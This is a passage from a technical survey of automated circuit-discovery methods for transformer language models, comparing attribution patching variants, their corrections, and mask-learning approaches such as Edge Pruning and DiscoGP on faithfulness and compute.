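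However, the gradient clearly overestimated the effects of some edges. Syed and colleagues took several of the worst outliers, all edges out of the embedding, and moved them gradually from their clean to their counterfactual values. The metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off or turned back, much as in the ReLU example. The researchers' explanation is that the model never receives a mixture of two token embeddings in normal use. Nanda had expected poor results at the embedding, because tokens are discrete and he doubted that the space between their embeddings had any simple structure.

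The method could recover the hand-found circuits despite its inaccurate scores because the test depends only on how the edges rank. Large errors do no harm as long as most hand-found edges stay near the top. The test also penalizes extra edges only lightly. Wrongly including 1% of the edges outside the circuit looks like a very small error on the curve, but in GPT-2 small it adds more than 300 edges, several times the 68 that ACDC kept for Greater-Than.

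Researchers later put less weight on matching hand-found circuits, for reasons that Syed and colleagues partly anticipated. The test works only on tasks whose circuits someone has already found by hand, but people need automatic methods for the other tasks. The hand-found circuits are also imperfect, and a method loses points if it finds an important edge that the original researchers missed.

Overlap is also a poor guide to whether a circuit works. It gives every edge equal weight, so a circuit that lacks one essential edge can score almost as well as a complete one. In a 2024 paper subtitled "Going Beyond Circuit Overlap When Finding Model Mechanisms", Hanna and colleagues argued for faithfulness as the main test. Faithfulness compares the circuit with the model itself, so it doesn't require an earlier circuit.

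### Building a circuit from the scores

EAP ranks edges, but a researcher still has to decide which to keep. The simplest rule is to keep the top n. Sun keeps the 200 highest-scoring components and calls this procedure naive but good enough in practice.

An alternative is to keep every edge whose score exceeds a threshold, but thresholds don't carry over between tasks. Syed and colleagues used thresholds of 0.077 on IOI, 0.244 on Docstring and 0.009 on Greater-Than for their example circuits. The scores are in the units of the metric, so a typical score on one task may be negligible on another. Keeping a fixed number of edges makes circuits easier to compare, provided the graphs define edges in the same way.

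Ranking edges by the magnitude of their scores keeps those with the largest effects, whether they help or hurt, while ranking by signed value keeps only the most helpful ones, which have the most negative scores when the patches are damaging. Suppose four edges contribute 2.0, 1.5, −1.2 and 0.7 to a logit difference of 3.0, their effects add up, and the empty circuit scores zero. The top three by magnitude give 2.3, a faithfulness of 0.77, and the top three by signed value give 4.2, a faithfulness of 1.4.

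Selecting edges by magnitude suits a researcher who wants to reproduce the model's behaviour, including the parts that work against the right answer. Selecting by signed value is better for finding what produces the right answer, but it leaves out the negative name movers in IOI and may also lose some edges from the earlier stages of the circuit. In Syed and colleagues' results, the scores of edges from induction heads averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of about 0.1, so many of these edges had a substantial positive or negative score. This may be because the same signal reaches both the name movers and the negative name movers.

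The top n edges may not form a connected circuit. EAP scores each edge with the rest of the model intact, so an edge into a component v can rank highly even if all the edges out of v fall just below the cut-off. The edge into v is then useless, because nothing v computes from its clean input can reach the output. The circuit can also keep an edge out of v but none of the edges into it.

The usual remedy is to remove every edge that isn't on a path from the embedding to the output. Under counterfactual ablation, this leaves the circuit's output unchanged. A component with no path from the embedding receives only counterfactual inputs, so it already produces the counterfactual output that ablation would insert. Under zero or mean ablation, removing such a component can change the circuit's score, because a component whose inputs are all zeros or averages doesn't necessarily output zero or its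 own average. Either way, the final circuit may have fewer than n edges, and papers should report how many remain.

**Greedy construction.** Another way to avoid dead ends is to grow the circuit backwards:

1. Start with only the output.
2. Among all the edges that lead into a component already in the circuit, add the one with the largest score.
3. Add that edge's sender to the circuit.
4. Repeat until the circuit has n edges.

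Every edge then has a route to the output, although some components may still have no path from the embedding and need removing. The drawback is that a high-scoring edge can't enter until something connects it to the output. If that connection has a low score, the algorithm may use up its n edges elsewhere. (The word "greedy" isn't used consistently. Sun applies it to plain top-n selection.)

Because the gradient scores are estimates, it makes sense to check the highest ones. Kramár and colleagues work down their ranked list of components and measure each one's true effect by exact patching. This removes false positives with a small fraction of the compute needed to patch everything, but it can't recover components with low gradient scores. They therefore propose also patching random groups of the remaining components, which gives a statistical bound on how large any missed effect could be.

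Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remain. On Docstring, the combination recovered the hand-found circuit better than EAP alone. Because ACDC removes edges one at a time, it can detect some interactions that EAP misses by scoring each edge separately. For example, if either of two edges is enough to produce the behaviour, both may score near zero, and top-n selection will then drop both. ACDC could remove one and then detect that the other had become essential when it tested that edge.

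Gradients can also account for some of these interactions if the researcher recalculates them after each round of removals. Nanda points out that every change to the proposed circuit changes the gradients. Removing edges in 20 rounds would take about 40 passes per pair of prompts instead of three, which is still far fewer than one pass per edge.

Some questions don't require a cut-off. Sun works mainly with the full set of edge scores, which he calls a soft circuit, and compares two soft circuits by the rank correlation of their edges. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but a soft circuit includes every edge, so a researcher can't test it by ablating the rest of the model.

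## Correcting the linear estimate

Attribution patching fails when the slope at one point is a poor predictor of the full patch's effect. Most of the corrections proposed since 2024 recompute a nonlinear step exactly, average the slope over several points or change the rules of the backward pass. The later discussion of MLP layers covers a Hessian-based correction, which estimates the second-derivative term directly. Even a perfect correction would only reproduce the scores from exact patching, which still tests each edge on its own.

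### Saturated attention

An attention head uses a softmax to convert its scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If only one key's score changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the key's score, relative to the other keys, is 6 in the clean run and −2 in the counterfactual run. Its weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the slope at 6 is about 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the drop is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, more than 40 times too small.

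AtP*, the method Kramár and colleagues developed, recomputes the softmax instead of approximating it. For each query, it works as follows:

1. Combine the counterfactual query with the clean keys and calculate the new attention weights.
2. Subtract the clean attention weights.
3. Take the dot product of this difference with the gradient of the metric with respect to the attention weights.

The estimate still treats everything after the softmax as linear. Keys take more work because one key affects the attention weights of every later query, so the method has to add up its effects on all of them. A simple implementation would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length, but Kramár and colleagues found one that takes no more compute than ordinary attention. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The position-aware method described earlier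 uses a similar idea for its edges between positions.

They tested the fix on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One pair of prompts asked which countries Barcelona and Beijing are in. In the largest model, the fix removed many of the false negatives among queries and keys, and it accounted for most of AtP*'s improvement on attention components.

The AtP* paper mainly measured the total compute needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including the exact patches that confirm them. Plain attribution patching needed less compute than every gradient-free alternative tested, such as patching random groups of components, and AtP* needed even less. The methods worked only somewhat less well when the paired prompts were unrelated passages of ordinary text, so the result doesn't seem to depend on closely matched prompts.

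### Effects that cancel

A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. If these effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can reduce the estimated total to zero. Suppose patching a neuron adds 1.00 to the metric directly and subtracts 0.90 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.10. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as a decrease of 1.00 instead of 0.90, the neuron scores zero.

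AtP* addresses this with GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer's output, recalculates every score, and repeats this for each of the model's L layers. A component's final score is the sum of the absolute values of its scores divided by L − 1, because blocking the component's own layer always gives it a score of zero.

In a 12-layer model, blocking the later layer in the example leaves the direct effect of 1.00, and blocking any other layer gives zero. The final score is 1.00 / 11, or about 0.09. This is so close to the true effect only by coincidence, but the neuron no longer scores zero.

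GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer, or about half that if the implementation reuses intermediate results. In Pythia-12B, it greatly improved the ranks of the three largest false negatives among neurons on the Barcelona prompt. To check whether cancellation had caused these false negatives, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with a direct effect. Cancellation between direct and indirect effects explains the two high ratios but not the zero, since that neuron had no direct effect to cancel. Its indirect effects may have cancelled each other.

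GradDrop helps most when researchers study a single prompt. The benefit shrinks when they average over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt pair often don't cancel on another. All these tests used scores for individual components or neurons, so they don't show how much AtP* would improve a circuit of edges.

### Averaging the slope along a path

Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG, which combines EAP with integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which parts of an input matter to a model's output. EAP-IG uses the average of the gradients at several points between the counterfactual and the clean input.

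In the earlier ReLU example, where x fell from 1 to 0, EAP estimated −2 for a true effect of −0.8. With five steps, the slopes of 2 × ReLU(x − 0.6) are:

| x | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slope | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The slope at exactly 0.6 is undefined, and software usually sets it to zero. The average slope is then 0.8, and multiplying it by the change of −1 gives −0.8, the true effect. For a restoring patch, the same average gives +0.8, whereas plain attribution patching gave zero. Five steps happen to give the exact answer here, but two steps, at 0.5 and 1.0, would give an average of 1.

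For an edge from u to v, the score is

score(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∂M/∂x_v

where the sum runs over m inputs. Input k is e′ + (k/m)(e − e′), with e and e′ the token embeddings of the clean and counterfactual prompts. With m = 1 the only input is the clean prompt, so the method is the same as EAP. EAP-IG can also use KL divergence from the full model, because the gradient is no longer zero once the input moves away from the clean prompt.

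### Interpolating inputs or activations

EAP-IG moves the whole input towards the counterfactual, whereas a patch changes only one edge, so the two can give different results. Suppose the metric is x × y, and both x and y fall from 1 to 0 between the clean and counterfactual runs. Patching x alone changes the metric from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. EAP estimates this correctly because the slope with respect to x is y, which is 1 in the clean run. EAP-IG with five steps averages the slope over y values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and estimates −0.6. More steps would move the estimate towards −0.5, further from the true effect.

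Interpolating the activation x while y stays at its clean value gives the correct −1. Marks and colleagues (2024) used this approach for sparse feature circuits, whose units are learned features instead of heads and MLP blocks. However, only components computed in parallel can share a pass. GPT-2 small has 25 such groups (the embedding, 12 attention layers and 12 MLP blocks), so five steps take about 125 passes per prompt pair. EAP-IG takes five forward and backward passes, plus a forward pass on the counterfactual prompt.

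In practice, the slower method doesn't seem worth the extra time. Hanna and colleagues compared the two methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small and found their circuits about equally faithful. They also tested a shortcut that moves all the activations at once, which did worse than EAP-IG on every task except IOI.

An even simpler method, which averages the gradients from just the clean and counterfactual prompts, did surprisingly well. In the ReLU example it gives −1, which is closer to −0.8 than EAP's −2. It needs two forward and two backward passes. EAP-IG beat it on only one of the six tasks, subject-verb agreement, so much of EAP-IG's advantage over EAP may come from using gradients near the counterfactual, not from following the path closely.

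The number of steps matters little for the same reason. Hanna and colleagues tried up to 50 steps on three tasks. The Greater-Than circuit was unfaithful with two steps, but the circuits were about equally good with three or more. The researchers chose five steps to leave a margin of safety.

### More faithful circuits from similar errors

EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks, but the improvement varied widely, from about 0.1 for small circuits on Greater-Than to at least 0.2 at every circuit size on naming the country for a given capital. The two methods differed little on IOI. With logit difference as the metric, both levelled off there at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8. Exact patching used the same prompts and also tested edges separately, so neither can explain the gap of about 0.2, which is a fairly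 direct measure of the faithfulness lost to the gradient approximation on IOI.

The largest difference was on subject-verb agreement, where EAP's circuits had zero faithfulness until they reached 1,000 edges. Many of the edges EAP selected led out of heads that had no incoming edges in the circuit. Removing such dead ends left the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits empty. EAP also scored the edge from the embedding to the first MLP block too low, although that edge is essential on this task.

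A circuit can overlap heavily with a reference circuit and still be unfaithful. At around 250 edges, the EAP circuit overlapped slightly more with the exact-patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did, but EAP's faithfulness was zero and EAP-IG's was high. Overlap with hand-found circuits can also be misleading. The smallest EAP circuit that included at least 90% of the hand-found components had a faithfulness of 0% on IOI and 51% on Greater-Than.

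More accurate scores don't fully explain the improvement. EAP and EAP-IG had similarly large average errors, and EAP's ranking of all the edges agreed better with exact patching than EAP-IG's did. But EAP-IG's scores had a higher linear correlation with the true effects, above 0.8 on every task, and its top 50 or so edges matched the exact ranking better. Most edges have almost no effect, so errors in ranking them hardly matter.

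Exact patching doesn't always find the most faithful circuit either. On a task about categories, where the model should complete "diamonds, and other" with "gems", EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness by 2,000 edges, while exact patching didn't. Hanna and colleagues warn that the EAP-IG circuit may have scored well because it left out heads that work against the right answer.

They repeated the comparison on GPT-2 XL and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, with 100 prompts per task and no exact patching. EAP-IG did better where the methods differed.

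### A path that follows the model

A straight path can pass through long stretches where the gradient is almost zero. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, examined one edge on IOI and found such stretches over roughly the first and last fifths of the path. They argue that these points make the scores unreliable, and they propose a path that adapts to the model:

1. Start at the clean activation.
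2. Measure the squared distance between the model's current output and its output with the counterfactual activation.
3. Calculate the gradient of that distance, and move one step of fixed length in the direction that reduces it fastest.
4. Repeat for k steps, then average the gradients of the loss at the points visited.
5. Multiply the average by the full difference between the clean and counterfactual activations.

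On six tasks in GPT-2 small, medium and XL, they report improving faithfulness by up to 17.7% over earlier gradient methods at the same circuit size. They also report that their circuits matched hand-found ones at least as well as those from earlier methods did. Each step needs one gradient to choose the direction and another for the score, so k steps take at least 2k backward passes.

The argument for avoiding flat stretches is weaker than the results. In the ReLU example, the three zero slopes bring the average down to the correct 0.8. A path that stayed where the slope is 2 would give EAP's estimate of −2 again. Multiplying an average slope by the full difference is accurate only if the points are spread evenly along the straight line. On a curved path, the calculation should multiply each slope by the movement at that step, which EAP-GP's score doesn't do. The update steps also don't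 guarantee that the path ends at the counterfactual activation. EAP-GP may still rank edges well, but its scores are better read as a ranking than as estimates of a patch's effect.

### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep attribution patching's single backward pass but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP works backwards from the output and divides it among the parts of the network that contributed to it. Its rules aim to keep the total the same from one layer to the next. In code, most of them amount to treating part of a nonlinear operation as a constant during the backward pass:

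- **Normalisation.** The scale factor is a constant, so changing one input doesn't rescale the others. Nanda made the same assumption for edges.
- **Activation functions.** GELU, the function in GPT-2's MLP blocks, multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1. The rule treats that factor as a constant.
- **Attention.** The attention weights are constants, and only the values carry relevance backwards.
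- **Gates.** Some newer models multiply two signals computed from the same input. The rule halves the gradient through the product so that the contribution doesn't count twice.

Linear layers keep their ordinary gradients.

The rule for activation functions replaces the slope of the curve at x with the slope of a straight line from the origin to the curve at x. If a neuron's input is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run, GELU's output falls from 0.84 to 0. The gradient at 1 is 1.08, which overestimates the drop, while the rule's coefficient of 0.84 gives it exactly. The rule is exact whenever the counterfactual input is zero, but not in general. It makes no difference for ReLU, so RelP would still estimate −2 in the earlier example.

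Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the attention rule but don't use it in their experiments. With that rule, every edge into a query or key would score zero, because the attention weights would be held fixed. RelP as they tested it therefore doesn't address saturated attention.

They compared RelP with ordinary attribution patching on 100 IOI prompts, using counterfactuals with the names swapped. This table gives the correlation of each method's scores with exact patching for four of their eight models, with attribution patching first and RelP second, rounded to two decimal places:

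| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and component type. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where both methods did well. The improvement was greatest for MLP outputs in the GPT-2 models. The first MLP block, where Nanda's estimates were also poor, may account for much of the low score in GPT-2 small, because one large error can greatly reduce a correlation. The results for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, were much weaker, and it isn't clear whether the cause is its size or its architecture.

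All of these figures come from one task with closely matched prompts, and they concern whole outputs, not edges. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did test circuits on subject-verb agreement in the 70-million-parameter Pythia, but those circuits were made of learned features. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and took a fraction of the computation.

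### Ranking components without counterfactuals

Every method so far misses anything the counterfactual leaves unchanged. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents spectral circuit analysis, which uses paraphrases instead of counterfactuals. It computes gradients with respect to the model's weights, not its activations. It assumes that, across paraphrases of a prompt, these gradients should be similar in what matters for the task and differ in what depends on the wording.

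1. Take 100 prompts with five paraphrases each. Calculate the gradient of the task loss for every paraphrase, and average the five gradients for each prompt.
2. Group the weights by layer and by type (attention or MLP). GPT-2 small has 24 such groups.
3. For each group, stack the 100 averaged gradients into a matrix and apply singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation. Keep enough directions to cover 95% of the total, measured by squared singular values.
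4. Measure how consistently the gradients in the group point the same way, on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. Score each head or MLP weight matrix by its share of the kept directions, divided by its number of weights and multiplied by the group's consistency.

The 500 forward and backward passes are about as many as EAP-IG needs for 100 prompt pairs with five steps, but gradients for every weight take far more memory. For GPT-2 small, the program used about 50 GB of ordinary memory and 80 GB of temporary storage.

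To test the rankings, Zhang and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked attention heads with their counterfactual values and measured how quickly the model's performance fell. On nine of twelve tasks in GPT-2 small, the method did about as well as EAP and EAP-IG. On the other three, replacing its top 20 to 40 heads lowered performance as much as replacing EAP-IG's top 5 to 15.

On IOI, they also compared the ranking with the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found by hand. The top ten heads were all in that circuit, as were EAP-IG's. (Over three random seeds, the average was 9.3 out of ten.) The method did worse further down the ranking. Its average precision, which measures how near the top the 26 heads appear, was 0.694, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for the EAP methods and about 0.18 for a random ranking. It ranked name movers high but missed many induction and duplicate token heads, which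 a counterfactual with swapped names also hides. Removing the counterfactual therefore didn't make the early part of the circuit easier to find.

The paraphrases may matter less than the theory implies. On IOI, average precision was 0.677 with two paraphrases per prompt and 0.651 with fifteen, even though averaging over more paraphrases should reduce the noise.

The method is also narrower than EAP because it ranks components, not edges. It considers only the value and output weights of each head, so it doesn't score the queries and keys that determine where the head attends. The loss usually still needs a wrong answer to compare with the right one. The only other model tested was Pythia-160M, where the method performed about as well as EAP-IG on six tasks and worse on the three involving gender or professions. On the two Greater-Than tasks, the scores were too unstable to compare any of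 the methods.

### Choosing a correction

| Method | Problem addressed | Passes per prompt pair | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AtP*, query and key fix | Saturated attention | EAP's, plus less than 2 forward | Far fewer missed queries and keys in Pythia-12B |
| AtP*, GradDrop | Cancelling effects | EAP's, plus 1 backward per layer | Better ranks for the 3 largest missed neurons on one prompt pair |
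| EAP-IG, 5 steps | Unrepresentative slope at the clean input | 6 forward, 5 backward | At least as faithful as EAP on 6 tasks |
| Average of the two end gradients | Same as EAP-IG | 2 forward, 2 backward | EAP-IG better on only 1 of 6 tasks |
| EAP-GP, k steps | Flat stretches of the straight path | At least 2k backward | Up to 17.7% more faithful |
| RelP | Normalisation and activation functions | 2 forward, 1 backward | Closer to exact patching in 23 of 24 comparisons on IOI |
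| Spectral circuit analysis | Need for counterfactuals | No pairs; 1 forward and 1 backward per paraphrase | Similar to EAP-IG on 9 of 12 tasks in GPT-2 small |

The evidence in the table comes from the papers that introduced each method, except for the average of the two end gradients, where it comes from a comparison by Hanna and colleagues. EAP-IG has had the most outside testing. *Beyond Patching* ran it on twelve tasks and found that it ranked heads well, and Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, covered below, compares it with EAP and other methods. The results in *RelP* also support Nanda's warning about attribution patching on the first MLP block, although he co-wrote both that paper and the AtP* paper.

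For a circuit of edges, EAP-IG with five steps is a sensible default. If that takes too much compute, averaging the gradients from the two prompts works nearly as well on most tasks and needs little more compute than EAP. The query and key fix is worth adding when studying where a head attends, and GradDrop is worth adding when making a claim about a single prompt.

RelP looks most useful for scoring large numbers of MLP neurons, where exact patching is impractical, but researchers should check it on a sample first. Whole MLP blocks can be patched exactly, since GPT-2 small has only 12 and patching them all takes 12 forward passes per prompt pair. Spectral circuit analysis is useful for finding candidate heads in tasks with no natural counterfactual. EAP-GP requires extra gradients, so researchers should compare it with EAP-IG on their own task, at equal compute, before adopting it.

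## Learning which edges to keep

Attribution methods score each edge separately and keep the highest-scoring ones, so the chosen edges may not work well together. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduces Edge Pruning, which selects the edges together instead. It gives every edge an adjustable mask and uses gradient descent to find a small set of edges that reproduces the full model's output.

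### A mask on every edge

In counterfactual ablation, each edge contributes i_e·z_u + (1 − i_e)·z′_u, with i_e either 1 or 0. During training, Edge Pruning freezes the model's weights and lets i_e take any value between 0 and 1. An edge with i_e = 0.7 carries 70% of the clean contribution z_u and 30% of the counterfactual contribution z′_u.

Each component now receives its own mixture, so the program keeps a list of all earlier outputs instead of storing the residual stream as a single total. This takes more memory.

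The gradient of the loss L with respect to a mask value is

∂L/∂i_e = (z_u − z′_u) · ∂L/∂x_v

This is the EAP score with its sign reversed and the loss in place of the metric. EAP calculates it once, in the intact model, while Edge Pruning recalculates it at every update, with the other edges already partly masked. Recalculating helps when either of two edges is enough to produce the behaviour, because EAP may then drop both. As one edge's mask falls, the loss becomes more sensitive to the other edge, which makes the optimiser more likely to keep it. Each gradient is still a linear estimate, but Edge Pruning uses it only to find the direction of the next update, not to estimate the effect of a whole patch.

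### Making the masks nearly binary

A circuit needs masks of exactly 0 or 1, and gradient descent can't train a hard switch. Edge Pruning therefore draws each mask from a "hard concrete" distribution, which is continuous but often gives exactly 0 or 1:

1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate s = sigmoid(⅔ · log(u/(1 − u)) + log α), where log α is the trainable number for that edge. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
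3. Stretch s to the range from −0.1 to 1.1.
4. Set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

When log α is 0, only about 5% of draws are exactly 0 or 1. When log α is 5, about 98% are exactly 1, and when it is −5, about 98% are exactly 0. The randomness also makes it hard for the optimiser to rely on an exact halfway value.

The loss has one part for matching the model and another for removing edges:

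L = KL(full model ‖ circuit) + λ₁(t − S) + λ₂(t − S)²

S is the current sparsity (the share of edges masked off), and t is the target sparsity. Training adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to increase the penalty while the circuit misses the target. In the GPT-2 runs, t rose from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 updates. Plain EAP can't use KL divergence because the gradient of KL is zero on the clean run, but here the sparsity penalty moves the model away from that point.

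Bhaskar and colleagues found that edge masks alone often failed to reach high sparsity. They added a mask for each component, which multiplies the masks on all its outgoing edges and can remove those edges together.

After training, they average all the mask values and choose a threshold that keeps that share of edges. If the average is 0.03, they keep about 3%. The threshold usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding the masks changes the circuit, since an edge kept with a mask of 0.6 goes from a mixture to its full clean value, so faithfulness has to be measured after rounding.

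Edge Pruning still depends on the prompts and counterfactuals. If z_u and z′_u are equal, the gradient from the KL term is zero, and the sparsity penalty removes the edge even if it is important. A mask trained on the "Sally gave" counterfactual can therefore miss the same early steps of IOI that exact patching misses.

### Results from 2024

Bhaskar and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, with separate prompts for training, validation and testing. On IOI with 30 sentence templates, an Edge Pruning circuit with 98.8% of edges removed (about 400 left) was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 96.8% removed (about 1,000 left). Edge Pruning was also clearly more faithful on Greater-Than. On IOI with a single template and on choosing "he" or "she" for a name, it was only competitive at low sparsity but slightly better at high sparsity.

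They also varied the number of IOI prompts, with every circuit at about 96.6% sparsity and every run on one H100 GPU. Lower KL divergence is better:

| Method | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACDC | 0.92 in 18,783 s | 0.88 in 40,759 s | Not run |
| EAP | 3.47 in 21 s | 3.66 in 43 s | 3.78 in 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 in 2,756 s | 0.22 in 2,931 s | 0.20 in 3,042 s |

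Edge Pruning's running time barely changes with the number of prompts because the number of updates is fixed. At 100,000 prompts it was four times as fast as EAP, but this matters little in practice because EAP's circuits got no better with more prompts, so a user could stop at 200.

EAP's divergence of more than 3 is surprisingly bad. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that similarly sized EAP circuits (963 edges) gave the same answer as the full model on 90% of unseen IOI prompts. The two studies used different prompts and measures, but EAP's poor result in the table may be partly due to the set-up.

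To test whether Edge Pruning could recover a known circuit, Bhaskar and colleagues used Tracr, which compiles a written program into a small transformer. One program calculated the fraction of x's so far in a sequence, and another reversed a list. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly. The list-reversing model required some tuning of the penalty, which is harder when the correct circuit is unknown. Compiled models are also much tidier than trained ones.

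The largest test used CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges, on Boolean expressions such as "(True and False) or True". Bhaskar and colleagues trained one circuit on prompts with an instruction and another on prompts with three worked examples. They then tested each on both kinds of prompt:

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
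| Trained with instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Trained with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

The overlap is more than 1,700 times what chance would give, which supports their conclusion that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both. Although the circuits match the full model's accuracy, each one gave a different answer from the model about 9% or 10% of the time, even on its own kind of prompt.

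### Pruning weights as well as edges

*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) presented DiscoGP, which masks individual weights as well as edges. An edge mask can show that a head matters, but it leaves all the head's weights in place, including those that serve other tasks. Masking weights can isolate the ones relevant to the task being studied.

DiscoGP rounds its masks during training. The forward pass uses a mask of exactly 0 or 1, and the backward pass uses the gradient of the underlying continuous value. The loss combines three aims:

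- The circuit should give the answer that the full model gives.
- The rest of the model, with the circuit removed, should be unable to choose between the possible answers.
- As few weights and edges as possible should remain.

The objective for the rest of the model is meant to make the circuit complete, but it only weakly guarantees this, because removing one essential edge can make the rest of the model fail even when it still contains other relevant edges.

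DiscoGP also replaces masked edges with zeros. Yu and colleagues object to counterfactual values because they retain information about the prompt. On IOI, clean and counterfactual signals had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 means they point in the same direction), compared with 0.597 for a completely different sentence. But researchers who use counterfactuals want this similarity because it lets them change only what the task depends on and keep the rest of the computation normal.

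On IOI in GPT-2 small, DiscoGP kept 1.79% of the weights and 2.03% of the edges and chose the right name every time. An ACDC circuit with 2.45% of the edges chose correctly 51.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. But the comparison replaced everything outside the circuit with zeros, which favours DiscoGP because it was trained that way. A circuit found by patching, like ACDC's, may not work under those conditions.

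*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) trains masks on components instead of edges, at several scales from whole blocks to single neurons.

### Filtering with EAP first

Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running a fast method before Edge Pruning to narrow the search. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) did this in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. They removed the edges with the lowest EAP scores and trained masks on the rest. On IOI in GPT-2 small, at about 94% sparsity, the hybrid took 1,579 seconds, 46% less than the 2,921 seconds for Edge Pruning alone. Faithfulness hardly changed, with a KL divergence of 0.188 for the hybrid and 0.190 for Edge Pruning alone, and logit differences of 3.42 and 3.48.

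Gu and colleagues also looked at the S-Inhibition heads, which stop the name movers from attending to the repeated name. EAP gave these heads low scores and dropped some of them at high sparsity. The hybrid kept heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 because its lenient EAP filter let them through, and mask training could then detect how useful they were in combination. This supports using a lenient filter rather than a strict one, but it doesn't show that the hybrid finds anything Edge Pruning would miss.

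The filter can also discard an important edge before mask training if a linearisation error gives that edge a score near zero. Gu and colleagues tested only one task and one model and did not optimise the filter's threshold. Checking several thresholds, or filtering with EAP-IG, would be sensible before relying on the method elsewhere.

*MechRL* (2026) also filters edges by attribution, but then uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning on twelve behaviours to choose which edges to remove. The trained policy can find circuits for new behaviours without a new search. According to the paper, it keeps some important edges that attribution ranks too low.

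### Finding a circuit or building one

EAP measures every edge in the intact model, whereas Edge Pruning measures edges in a model it has already altered and rewards any combination that gives the right output. This difference is Edge Pruning's main advantage over EAP, but also the source of the main objection to it. With tens of thousands of edges to choose from, the optimiser may find a subnetwork that performs the task in a way the full model never does.

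A replication of Gao and colleagues (2025) found this happening. Gao and colleagues train transformers in which most weights are zero, then prune them to a small circuit for each task. The replication used three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified IOI with "him" or "her" as the answer, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a full stop or a question mark. It reproduced most of the original results, and the circuits were small and looked interpretable, but four further tests suggested that they were unfaithful to the model.

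One test used a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although there was no reason to expect the model to contain one. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task was harder.

The attention patterns could also differ. In the full model, one head attended strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had no queries or keys for that head, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the values it kept were large only at names.

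Some nodes also changed roles. One node separated questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

Finally, the circuits could fail on new prompts. In the simplified IOI task, the pronoun refers to the first of two people, as in "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The pruning data always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the gender opposite to the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a low loss, but many of the resulting circuits got almost every prompt wrong when both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those prompts.

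In a reply, another researcher reported similar problems in a different kind of pruned graph. Removing many nodes at once allows the optimiser to produce a set of removals whose errors cancel. The suggested remedy is to ablate random or adversarially chosen subsets of the components outside the circuit, so that the optimiser can't tune one fixed set of removals to make the errors cancel.

This evidence doesn't transfer directly to Edge Pruning. The replication masked nodes in small, specially trained models, replaced them with zeros and trained only on the task's answer. Edge Pruning matches the full model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which rules out the nonsense task, because the full model doesn't give those answers. Its counterfactual values also preserve more of the normal computation than zeros do. But its loss never compares attention patterns or activations inside the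 circuit with those in the full model, so a circuit could still get the right output through a different computation.

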